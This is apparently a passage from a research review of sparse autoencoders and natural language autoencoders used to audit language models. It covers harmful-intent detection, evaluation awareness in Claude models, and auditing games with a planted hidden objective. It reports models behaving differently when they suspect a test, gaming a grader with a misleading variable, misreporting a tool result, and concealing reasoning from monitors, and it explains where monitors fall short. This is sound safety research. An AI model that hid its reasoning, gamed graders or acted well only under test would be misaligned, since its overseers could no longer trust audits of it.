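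### How a narrower latent can silence a general one

Absorption, which kept the latent for words beginning with S from firing on "short", could explain why it takes so many latents to detect a broad concept. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the phenomenon in *A is for Absorption* and traced it to hierarchies, in which one variable is active only when another is.

They first reproduced absorption on artificial data. The data had four variables with perpendicular directions of length 1, one active in 25 percent of samples and the others in 5 percent each. When the variables were independent, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them perfectly. They then made one of the rarer variables, $f_1$, active only when the common variable, $f_0$, was. The latent for $f_0$ now fired only when $f_0$ was active and $f_1$ was not, and the latent for $f_1$ pointed along the sum of the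 two directions.

The merged direction lowers the L1 penalty, as it does for two variables that always occur together. The general latent would make the reconstruction worse if it fired too, so training suppresses it when the merged latent fires. Training a TopK SAE favors absorption for a similar reason, since absorption frees one of the K slots for active latents.

In Gemma 2 2B, the latent for words beginning with S had an F1 of 0.81 but did not fire on "short". Another latent fired instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar as the S latent's to the direction of a probe for the letter S, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added roughly the same amount of first-letter information. Removing this second latent's contribution sharply reduced the model's ability to name the first letter. When the team first took the probe's direction out of the latent, removing the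 latent's contribution no longer had much effect. The dictionary therefore still contained the first-letter information that the model used, but in a latent that appeared to be about something else.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Their count is probably too low, because it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed information or where the general latent fires weakly. Each narrow latent that a wider dictionary adds could stop a general one from firing.

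Harmful requests form the same kind of hierarchy. Every request for help with fraud is a harmful request, so a dictionary with a latent for fraud may have a general latent for harmful requests that does not activate on fraud. A classifier would then need the general latent and many of the narrower ones, which fits the improvement Smith and colleagues saw as they added latents. They list absorption among the known flaws of SAEs but do not show that it caused their result. The first-letter evidence also concerns a simple property of single words, whereas harmful intent depends on a whole prompt.

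Absorption is most dangerous when someone monitors only one general latent and assumes a request is harmless if that latent doesn't fire. An auditor who reads every active latent would at least see the one for fraud. Absorption also requires a narrower latent, so the general latent should still fire on kinds of harmful requests too rare to have their own latent.

### Training the dictionary on chats

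The main defence of SAEs is that the DeepMind dictionary was trained on the wrong text. The public SAEs for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B were trained on that model's activations, but the text was ordinary documents formatted as user prompts, with no actual replies from the model. Harmful requests are rare in such text, so the loss calculation predicts that the dictionary will have few latents for them.

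Smith and colleagues tested this by using chats to train new SAEs and to fine-tune the public ones. Both helped. Fine-tuning closed about half of the gap between the latents and the linear probe, and in some cases the best single latent came close to the probe even on unfamiliar prompts. The reconstruction improved less, with its loss of AUROC falling by about a fifth, from 0.048 to 0.039.

The team also added the prompts from the probing experiment to the fine-tuning data, sometimes repeating them several times. This made no clear difference, although it should have helped a great deal if rarity were the only problem. Replacing some existing latents with fresh ones before fine-tuning, to give the SAE room for new concepts, did not clearly help either. The measurements were noisy and the fine-tuning was short, so these experiments could have missed a modest benefit. Still, the results suggest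 that rarity explains only part of the gap.

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) supports the defence more strongly, and is the source of the finding on refusal that Sharkey and colleagues cite. Kissane and colleagues trained two SAEs on activations from a small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. One used text from the Pile, a large collection of general text, and the other used the LMSYS conversations. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens, with identical settings.

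The test measured how well each SAE captured the refusal direction, which other researchers had shown controls whether a model refuses. The team found this direction by subtracting the average activation at the end of 64 harmless instructions from the average at the end of 64 harmful ones, then tried to rebuild it from a few latents of each SAE. A single latent from the chat SAE did better than 32 latents from the Pile SAE. The two SAEs differed much less on an ordinary measure of quality, with the chat SAE explaining 81 percent of the variance on chats and the Pile SAE 75 percent.

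The most important latents in the chat SAE fired at the end of harmful requests, just before the model refused. In the Pile SAE, the latent closest to the refusal direction fired on or around words such as "bomb", whether or not anyone was asking for help. The team attributes this to the fact that general text often mentions harmful things but rarely contains harmful instructions. Similarly, Claude's dictionaries had latents for the topic of deception but not necessarily for Claude deceiving its user.

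Removing the direction of the best chat latent from the model's activations prevented refusals slightly more effectively than removing the refusal direction itself, so the latent captured something that the model uses. The choice of training text mattered more than the choice of model. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on chats captured the chat model's refusal direction better than the SAE trained on the chat model's activations on the Pile.

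These results look better for SAEs than DeepMind's, but the test was easier because it used a direction taken from undisguised instructions, whereas DeepMind tested whether latents could detect harmful intent disguised in new ways. Kissane and colleagues also studied only one very small model, with one training run for each dataset.

### Dictionaries for one subject

Chats are still a broad category, and a concept can be rare even there. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, propose specialised sparse autoencoders, which concentrate on one subject. Training works as follows:

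1. Collect a small set of example texts on the subject, called the seed data.
2. Search a large general corpus for similar texts. The best simple method represents each text as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and picks the texts closest to the seed data.
3. Fine-tune an existing general SAE on the texts found.
4. Optionally, replace the average loss with one that gives more weight to badly reconstructed examples.

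The loss in the last step, for a batch of $N$ examples with individual losses $L_i$, is

$$\frac{1}{t} \log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{tL_i}\right)$$

As $t$ approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average, and as $t$ grows, it approaches the largest single loss. Suppose 99 examples have a loss of 1 and one example, which contains a rare concept, has a loss of 5. The rare example's weight in each update is 1 percent with the ordinary average and about 97 percent with $t = 2$.

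The new loss directly counteracts the disadvantage of rare variables, but it favours whatever the SAE reconstructs worst, which may not be rare. In a test on a tiny language model, it lowered the largest errors and the errors on rare words but slightly raised the average error.

In a test on physics, 9,200 tokens of seed data were used to find 13.9 million tokens of related web text. With the same number of active latents, the language model predicted text from physics papers better using the specialised SAE than using an SAE fine-tuned on the whole web corpus. More of the papers' rare words were also among the ten words that some latent in the specialised SAE promoted most. This is only rough evidence about rare concepts, because words and concepts are different things. Training repeatedly on the seed data made the SAE worse on physics texts in another format, which suggests that it had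 begun to learn the style of the examples.

The team also tested whether the method helps remove a bias. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could rely on gender instead of profession. Then they removed the latents most responsible for its reliance on gender. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, on the worst of the four combinations of gender and profession. The narrow dictionaries are general ones cut to an eighth of their width, and the last column is for a classifier retrained after the removal.

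| Dictionary | Latents | Worst group | Worst group after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 32,768 | 76.0 | 89.0 |
| Specialised | 32,768 | 88.5 | 89.5 |
| General, narrow | 4,096 | 48.6 | 57.1 |
| Specialised, narrow | 4,096 | 78.8 | 88.5 |

Specialisation helped most when the dictionary was narrow, as expected if latents are scarce. At full width, retraining removed nearly all of the advantage. The task is also fairly easy, since gender is a common concept and Marks notes that deleting gendered words from the biographies works well too. Muhamed and colleagues suggest using specialised SAEs to detect deception but did not try it.

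### Safety latents in Safe-SAIL

In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) extended the approach by training SAEs for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on questions and answers about pornography, politics, violence and terrorism. To find the relevant latents, they had a language model remove the sensitive concept from each sensitive query while changing as little else as possible. A latent that fired on the original query but not on the rewritten one probably responded to the concept. They published explanations for 1,758 safety-related latents.

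The number of such latents in an SAE depended heavily on K, the number of latents active per token. The table shows results for TopK SAEs with 20,480 latents, trained on the output of one component in a middle layer.

| K | Safety-related latents | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 366 | 0.0346 |
| 200 | 1,160 | 0.0191 |
| 500 | 775 | 0.0125 |
| 1,000 | 264 | 0.0061 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0.0004 |

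The SAE with the lowest error had no safety-related latents. Its K was almost as large as the number of dimensions in the activation, 2,048, so nearly any set of directions would have given a low error.

The latents were mostly precise but narrow. Weng and colleagues accepted a latent if more than 75 percent of the queries it fired on contained the concept and it fired on more than 20 percent of the queries containing the concept. They set the second limit low because a typical latent covers one specific part of a subject. An auditor would therefore need many latents to cover a subject, and gaps could remain. For example, three latents tracked whether a web address belonged to a pornographic site, but they were barely active for OnlyFans, even though the model confidently described it as an adult content site. Other latents may have carried the information, or the model's internal association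 between OnlyFans and adult content may have been weak.

All these SAEs were trained on text about the four subjects, so the counts don't show how many of the latents a general dictionary would have had. The team says the collection does not yet cover deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals.

### The cost of choosing the text

All these remedies require deciding what the SAE should learn from. Training on chats requires the least prior knowledge, because anyone auditing a chat model can do it without suspecting a particular problem. Training a specialised SAE requires examples of the subject, and Safe-SAIL's method for finding latents requires naming the concept to omit from the rewritten query.

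The possible gain from searching for related text is large. If a concept appears on one token in 10 million in general text, a sample of 13.9 million tokens, the size of the physics set, would contain it about once. If the search made the concept 1,000 times as common, a sample of that size would contain it about 1,400 times. But the search finds only texts that resemble the seed data, and Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that unrepresentative seed data could lead the SAE to miss relevant concepts. For instance, a search seeded with examples of lying about facts might not find texts about deliberately doing badly on a test.

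An auditor who has good examples of the concept, and similar texts without it, can also train a linear probe. Kissane and colleagues needed only 64 pairs of instructions to find the refusal direction, and the DeepMind probe took little compute to train and was nearly perfect. A specialised dictionary has a clearer advantage when the auditor knows the subject but not the variable. For example, Bricken and colleagues added texts about biological weapons and found latents for particular details of the topic.

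Marks describes another case in which an auditor may suspect a variable but lack the data to train a probe for it. The auditor may want to know whether a model gives the answer it believes to be correct or the answer it expects the user to believe. The two are usually the same, so it may be hard to build a dataset that separates them. If a dictionary happened to have a latent for each, the auditor could tell them apart without such data. Marks thinks most of the value of interpretability lies in cases like this, and only about 35 percent in finding problems that nobody anticipated. Another commenter doubted that such cases would arise often if researchers put as much effort into creating datasets as into interpretability.

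## Evaluation awareness in Claude models

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that somebody is testing it. It matters for safety because a model that behaves well only when it expects a test could pass an audit and still cause harm after deployment. In the study of harmful intent, people could label each prompt by reading it, but reading a prompt doesn't show whether the model believes it is being tested. Researchers have to infer that belief from the model's words, its activations or its reactions to more and less realistic tests.

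### Rare in chats, common in tests

How often evaluation awareness appears depends heavily on the text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) estimates this from the activations of Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). It reports signs of evaluation awareness in less than 1 percent of real conversations on Claude.ai, in 16 percent of runs of a test that gives Claude the chance to take destructive actions while coding, and on 26 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The full paper, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), also reports such signs in 2 of 50 internal sessions with the coding tool Claude Code, both of which were about designing evaluations.

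What a model says about being tested is a different measure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report released with the model, includes results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in 2.3 percent of the institute's test interactions, compared with about 11 percent for two earlier Claude models. When the institute asked directly, Opus 4.6 recognised a single interaction as an evaluation 45.5 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent or less for the earlier models. Opus 4.6 therefore mentioned testing least often, even though it recognised tests most often when asked. Apollo Research, another outside group, found that early versions of Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested so often that it declined to give a formal assessment, so the rate of such mentions also varied between tests.

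AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers more recent models. In 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings.

| Text | Model | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai conversations | Opus 4.6 | Signs in activations | Under 1% |
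| Claude Code sessions | Opus 4.6 | Signs in activations | 4% |
| Destructive coding test | Opus 4.6 | Signs in activations | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Opus 4.6 | Signs in activations | 26% |
| AISI's sabotage tests | Opus 4.6 | Mentions being evaluated | 2.3% |
| AISI's pre-release test | Mythos 5.2 | Considers whether it is being evaluated | 96% |

Only the first four rows are directly comparable, and they differ by a factor of more than 25. This reference's own calculation, below, shows what such differences could mean for a dictionary. Suppose that awareness, when present, lasts for the whole transcript, and that ordinary documents never activate it. If 1 percent of an SAE's training tokens come from chats, and the model is aware in 1 percent of those chats, the variable is active on one training token in 10,000. It would be active on about a quarter of tokens in SWE-bench Verified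 transcripts, and on almost all tokens in transcripts like those from AISI's Mythos test.

Awareness might instead appear on only 1 percent of the tokens in each of those transcripts. It would then appear on one token in a million in the first dictionary's training data, which is about the frequency threshold for the smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary. The same variable could therefore be too rare for one dictionary and nearly constant in the training data of another.

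### How Anthropic used awareness latents

For the audit of Opus 4.6, Anthropic trained an SAE on activations from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. It used a version partway through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Anthropic then applied the same SAE to other versions, after checking that its reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on them. That stability suggests the SAE still captured common variables, but the check could miss a rare variable that appeared later in training, because it would hardly change the average error.

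Anthropic found the awareness latents by searching for a concept it had chosen in advance, which is closer to training a probe than to open-ended discovery. It listed concepts including evaluation awareness, deception and distress, and an automated pipeline built pairs of contrasting texts for them. The team used these pairs to identify the matching latents, monitored those latents on a fraction of the post-training transcripts, and had Claude filter the flagged transcripts for notable cases.

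One group of these latents fired for a genuine reason on about one in 1,000 transcripts from reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model gets rewards for its behaviour. Some of these transcripts came from an exercise meant to teach Claude not to be drawn into ever more flattering conversations. The exercise began partway through an emotionally intense exchange, and Claude said it suspected that somebody was testing its boundaries. In other transcripts, Claude was stuck on a task it had come to think was impossible, such as using an empty database or proving a false theorem.

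The latents helped Anthropic find these cases among a very large number of transcripts. However, Anthropic notes that Claude typically also expressed its suspicion in words, so a text search could have found many of the same transcripts. The system card's count also does not measure how often the model was aware while the latents were inactive. That would require an independent sign of awareness on the same transcripts.

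Latents were more useful for discovery when researchers started from odd behaviour instead of a concept. In one test, Anthropic rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. Claude reported that the tool had returned 491. Active latents for software bugs and deception made the team suspect that Claude was deliberately misreporting the result.

The team then built an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each internal unit contributes to an output. The units came from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE. In the graph, the tool's answer competed with a stronger influence, an answer that Claude had already worked out while reading the question. Latents for deception fired only after Claude had given the wrong report, which suggests that the model registered the discrepancy afterwards and had not planned to deceive. An auditor who checked which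 latents fired but not when would probably have reached the wrong conclusion.

Anthropic also used inactive latents as evidence. When a researcher asked for help disguising evaluation prompts so that a model could not recognise them, Claude refused, partly because it said this would undermine safety evaluations. The objection was strange because the disguise was meant to improve the evaluations, so the team wondered whether it was a cover story. They found no active latents for concealment or false excuses beyond those already active on the user's prompt. This is some evidence against a cover story, but the dictionary may lack a reliable latent for this kind of excuse.

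### Suppressing the representation

To find out whether evaluation awareness affects behaviour, Anthropic tried to suppress it. The team used directions built from pairs of prompts, as persona vectors are, rather than SAE latents. In each pair, one prompt indicated a test and the other did not. One pair described the assistant as either being tested in a simulated conversation or simply talking with a user. Another presented the scenario as either fictional or real. During the tests, the researchers pushed the model's activations along these directions, away from evaluation awareness, and used random directions as a control.

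Suppressing Opus 4.6's representation of evaluation awareness made it cooperate somewhat more with harmful instructions and attempts at misuse, but had limited effects on other tests. Anthropic suggests that the model may behave worse in situations it classifies as real, in which case ordinary tests make it look too safe. Anthropic's other explanation is that checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, including in real use. Suppressing the representation would then impair a working safeguard.

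Suppressing evaluation awareness can have an effect only when the model has some. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later reanalysed transcripts from nine of the alignment tests in this audit, they found almost no awareness, spoken or unspoken, in six of them, even without suppression. This may partly explain why suppression had a limited effect. The limited effect does not show that the model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test.

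These experiments also provide little evidence about the dictionary. They show that a direction built from contrasting prompts influences behaviour, but a latent with a similar label might have a different direction or activate on only some of the relevant texts.

### How natural language autoencoders work

The same system card describes "activation oracles", models that write free text about an activation. These were apparently an early form of the natural language autoencoder (NLA), since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present some of the same case studies under that name. An NLA uses ordinary language in place of the dictionary. One model, the activation verbalizer, explains an activation in text, and a second, the activation reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone.

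Both start as copies of the model under study, and training works as follows:

1. Take activations from the ends of text snippets, and have Claude Opus 4.5 describe what a language model would need to keep track of at that point.
2. Train the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the descriptions. Without this preparation, the verbalizer writes nonsense.
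3. Draw new activations. For each one, insert the activation $h$ into the verbalizer's prompt in place of a token and let it write an explanation $z$.
4. Give $z$ to the reconstructor and compare the result, $\mathrm{AR}(z)$, with $h$.
5. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce the error, and use reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer more likely to write explanations that lead to small errors. A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to its starting point, which helps to keep the text readable. Repeat from step 3.

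The loss is the average squared error, and the team reports it as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2, \qquad \mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation, so a reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0. The preparation stage typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

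This loss doesn't reward explanations for being true or even meaningful, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. The team tested for this by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The FVE dropped only slightly, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the text.

The method is unsupervised because nobody specifies which properties the verbalizer should mention. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian well before the message contained any obvious clue, and the team then found faulty training examples that paired translated English prompts with answers in the original language. An SAE latent for Russia started firing at the same point, so either method could have led to the discovery in this case.

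### Awareness that Claude does not express

To measure evaluation awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from Claude's responses in each transcript and generated an explanation for each token. Another model then judged whether each explanation showed awareness of a test. The researchers counted a transcript as aware if at least one of its explanations was judged positive. Two of them checked 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the judge model on 97 percent.

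The team applied this to seven alignment tests and nine capability tests. They treated the 4 percent rate in Claude Code sessions as an approximate noise floor. Awareness exceeded 5 percent in 10 of the 16 tests, and in 7 of those 10 Claude never mentioned being tested. Spoken awareness exceeded 5 percent only in a test in which Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. In one run of that test, Claude voiced no suspicion, but an explanation included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

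Because nobody can observe what the model believes, the team checked whether the measure changed when it should. First, measured awareness was higher in tests than in real use. Second, they added awareness directions from the earlier audit to the model's activations in six tests. Measured awareness rose in all six when they pushed towards awareness and fell in all six when they pushed away from it. Third, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven tests to be more realistic, for example by turning a formal chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured awareness was equal or lower in all eleven, though several of the differences were within noise.

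Adding the direction is the weakest of these checks, because the verbalizer may have just described what the researchers added. The drop when they subtracted it is more informative, since it suggests that the model's existing awareness lies partly along the same direction. The rewritten prompts are the most independent check, but they change a task's wording as well as its realism.

The judge counted explanations such as "consistent with swebench task format" as evidence of awareness. But a model could recognise a famous benchmark's format from its training data without inferring that it is being tested. The 26 percent for SWE-bench Verified may therefore include some cases where the model only recognised the source.

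The 50-token rule also makes the percentages hard to interpret. A rate of 26 percent per transcript could arise if each explanation had an independent chance of about one in 170 of mentioning a test, or if about a quarter of transcripts contained awareness on every token. The percentages do not distinguish a variable that is briefly active in many transcripts from one that is constantly active in a few, and a dictionary would treat the two very differently.

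The measure seems to miss a good deal of awareness. In the blackmail test, it detected less than Claude expressed openly, partly because the responses ran to thousands of tokens. If a statement of suspicion takes up 1 percent of a response, a sample of 50 random tokens has about a 40 percent chance of including any of it. The team also found that even tokens right next to such statements did not yield explanations that mentioned awareness. They advise using the measure to compare tests or conditions, not to estimate how strongly Claude believes it is being tested.

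Linear probes or a direct question might also detect unspoken awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that asking a model about the transcript may lead it to notice clues it had not put together when it wrote its response, and that a deceptive model might lie. By contrast, the verbalizer sees only one activation, and its training rewards it for describing that activation fully.

NLAs also revealed unstated reasoning about grading in Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. In one training task, the instructions forbade macros. The model used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The NLA explanations described this as a way to mislead whoever graded the task, but Claude's output did not mention a grader. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that in early versions of the model, an internal representation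 of guilt and shame was active while the model did something wrong. Anthropic was fairly confident that the bad behaviour came from trying to complete the user's task and not from a hidden goal.

An experiment on Opus 4.6 tested whether such explanations correspond to something that affects behaviour. A user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The explanations mentioned both the reward and a suspicion that this was an alignment test. The team replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the explanations, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to Claude's activation at one token of the system prompt. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than when the team added a random direction. The behaviour depended on small details of the prompt,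 and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### Invented details and cost

NLA explanations often contain false statements about the text. For a passage on Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Others quoted sentences that were not in the text. General statements about a text's theme were more often true than specific details, and even false statements were usually related to the subject. The rate of false statements stayed roughly the same throughout training.

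True statements are more likely than false ones to recur in explanations of neighbouring tokens, and deleting them from an explanation usually worsens the reconstruction more. The effect of deletion is too noisy to show whether a particular statement is true, so the team reads explanations for recurring themes and checks important findings by other methods.

This advice suits persistent variables, because they can recur from token to token, but it works against variables that are active only briefly. If Claude represented a plan to deceive on a single token, the one explanation that mentioned the plan would look like an invention.

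The verbalizer's statements about what Claude suspects matter most in an audit and are the hardest to check, because a reader can't compare them with the text as they could a supposed quotation. The verbalizer is a full language model, so it might infer more than the activation contains. If the activation represents an improbable story about an engineer's affair, the verbalizer could conclude by itself that the story is a test. SAE latents and linear probes have much less capacity for this kind of error because they are simple calculations.

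Compute also limits coverage. An NLA generates hundreds of tokens for each activation, which becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. SAEs and probes need so little compute that developers might run them on every token during training. An auditor could use one of these methods to choose tokens for an NLA, but would then miss anything that method didn't flag.

### What a text bottleneck favours

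An SAE needs a latent for each variable it represents separately, which puts rare variables at a disadvantage. An NLA doesn't need a dedicated latent, because language already has words for an obscure chemical element or a small London borough. If a variable adds a component of size $s$ to an activation, perpendicular to everything else, this report calculates that an explanation omitting it adds about $s^2$ to the squared error on that token. This added error doesn't depend on how often the variable appears in the dataset, so the frequency threshold found for Claude 3 Sonnet has no direct counterpart for NLAs.

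Frequency still matters for training, because the verbalizer has to learn to mention a variable and the reconstructor has to learn which direction the words stand for, and both get little practice with rare variables. Initializing both as copies of the model helps, because the copies already have the model's knowledge. In an audit of a model with a planted flaw, an NLA mentioned the hidden objective even though the NLA's training text contained nothing about it.

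The stronger bias is probably against variables that are weak on each token. The explanations are short, usually four or five snippets, so they may leave out a weak variable and describe the topic, the genre and the grammar of the current sentence instead. The team scales every activation to length 1, so a component of size 0.1 contributes only 0.01 to the squared error. The finished NLAs leave 20 to 40 percent of the variance unexplained, far more than such a component accounts for. The explanations could therefore omit a faint suspicion on every token, even if it lasted for a whole conversation. A turn-averaged SAE would suit such a variable better.

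The preparation stage may add its own bias. Claude Opus 4.5 had instructions to list the four or five features most important for predicting the next words, in order of importance. A belief with no immediate effect on the next words would rank low. The style of these descriptions survives the later training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the stage introduces unknown biases.

Some information may also be hard to put into words. The team gives the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. A model may be unable to describe its trigger even though mechanistic methods can detect it. But a verbalizer may be able to decode information stored in a nonlinear form, which SAEs and linear probes can miss.

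An NLA can also fail to mention something that is constant across its training data. The last step of the reconstructor includes a learned offset, which can supply whatever all training activations share, much as a decoder bias does in an SAE. If Claude suspected a test throughout the NLA's training data, mentioning the suspicion would not improve the reconstruction. This was unlikely with evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6, because about 95 percent of the NLA's training text resembled ordinary documents, and the rest came from transcripts of earlier Claude models. But this risk is a reason not to train an NLA only on the tests that auditors want to study.

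### When a model almost always suspects a test

Auditors have less and less unsuspecting behaviour to study in newer Claude models. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29 percent of transcripts. Anthropic used a stricter measure for Mythos 5.2, from November 2026. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes this measure from the system card. An investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript from the automated audits, and a judge scored the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence linked evaluation awareness to a specific choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with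 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

This figure does not conflict with AISI's 96 percent, because the two groups used different tests and considering whether a situation is a test is a much weaker criterion than acting on the belief that it is one. Cheema objects that the system card contains almost no information on how, or how much, awareness changes the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one limitation of its risk assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

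Near-constant awareness weakens any method that relies on a contrast. Let $q_1$ be the share of runs in which the model suspects a test when the prompt indicates one, and $q_0$ the share when the prompt indicates real use. If suspicion adds a component of size $a$, the difference between the two average activations along that direction is

$$(q_1 - q_0)\,a$$

With $q_1 = 0.96$ and $q_0 = 0.01$, the difference is $0.95a$. But if the model still suspects a test 90 percent of the time when the prompt indicates real use, the difference falls to $0.06a$, about a sixteenth as much. Random noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so measuring the smaller difference with the same relative precision would take about 250 times as many prompts.

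As the difference in the model's belief between the two prompts gets smaller, the other differences between the prompts do not. The words about testing in one prompt, for example, have their own effect on the activations. The resulting direction therefore represents the topic of testing more and the model's suspicion less. Suppressing that direction might leave the suspicion largely intact, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that awareness does not affect behaviour. Choosing SAE latents by contrasting pairs has the same problem.

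Comparing test transcripts with real conversations would restore the difference in whether the model believes it is being tested, but the two also differ in length, subject and use of tools. Comparing runs of the same test avoids this problem but leaves few runs without suspicion. If the model considers the possibility of a test in 96 percent of runs, it would not do so in only about 20 of 500. Even if the model showed no bad behaviour in those 20, its true rate of bad behaviour without suspicion could be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Those runs might also be unusual in other ways, for instance because the task ended early.

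The problem is less severe if the suspicion is brief. AISI's 96 percent is a share of runs, not tokens, and a model can consider the possibility once and then continue the task. The variable would then change within almost every run, so an SAE that treats tokens separately would still have a contrast to learn from. A turn-averaged SAE would dilute the signal.

The model's written reasoning could help show which of these is true, but it may become less reliable as evidence. 凤凰网 reports that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when AISI instructs them to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning that they were being monitored. A drop in how often a model mentions being tested could therefore mean that it suspects tests less often,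 or only that it writes about its suspicions less.

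## Models with a planted flaw: what auditors found

Nobody can check directly what Claude believes about being tested, so studies of evaluation awareness have no known answer to compare their results with. In an auditing game, researchers create a known answer by training a flaw into a model, then ask auditors who don't know what the flaw is to find it. The researchers can then count how often auditors succeed, and compare those who have an SAE with those who don't.

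### A model that exploits its reward model

Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published an auditing game of this kind in March 2025. The flaw involved reward models, which score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to give high-scoring answers. If a reward model has biases, the language model can learn to exploit them instead of being helpful.

The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe two stages of training:

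1. The organisers added synthetic documents to the model's pretraining text. These described an invented University of Oxford paper on 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Others were harmful, such as an aversion to advising users to see a doctor.
2. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases in its answers and to conceal that it was doing so.

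The model's hidden objective was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. This objective was behind all its odd habits, such as putting chocolate in an omelette recipe, so an auditor who noticed only the chocolate would not have found the objective itself.

Of the four human teams that investigated the model, three found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The interpretability audit used an SAE trained on data that included the synthetic documents, and examined the latents active on the token that introduces the assistant's reply.

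### Reading latents or searching the training data

Human auditors can play such an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore had AI agents play it many times. The agents could talk to the model, search its training data by meaning and use interpretability tools. In one run, the agent used interpretability to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often, then tested the hypothesis and confirmed it.

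A single agent found the hidden objective in 13 percent of runs. Agents often fixed on an early hypothesis, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42 percent. Both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to finding the objective. The team had used this auditing game while developing the agents, so the rates may be higher than they would be on an unfamiliar model.

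Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the earlier agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the flawed model, but failed with one trained on text that lacked the synthetic documents. They suggest that the first SAE may have worked as a complicated way of searching the training data. The texts an auditor reads to interpret a latent about reward-model biases could be the same synthetic documents that reveal the flaw.

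This fits the frequency threshold in Claude 3 Sonnet. General text rarely mentions a documented set of reward-model biases, but adding the documents makes the concept common enough for the SAE to learn. Unlike the researchers who added texts about biological weapons, an auditor who has all of a model's training data could train the SAE on that data without suspecting any particular topic.

### Finding the motive without the training data

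In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in text. They trained an NLA and an SAE on generic data without the synthetic documents. They chose an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no knowledge of the original game. The agent succeeded only if its report established that the audited model knew its behaviour exploited documented biases.

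| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the NLA | Effect of adding the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents could find the motive | No reliable gain |
| Pretraining text only | No gain over searching | No reliable gain |
| All training data | Higher success rate | No reliable gain |

In a typical successful run without training data, the agent got the model to show an odd habit, such as putting chocolate in a recipe. It then applied the NLA to the answer and found explanations describing the habit as a known reward-model bias. These explanations appeared most often on the token that introduces the assistant's reply.

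The SAE had latents for individual biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias. The individual biases involved common concepts, while the motive that connected them was very rare in the SAE's training data. The NLA helped agents connect the biases to the motive but did not significantly increase the number of biases they found.

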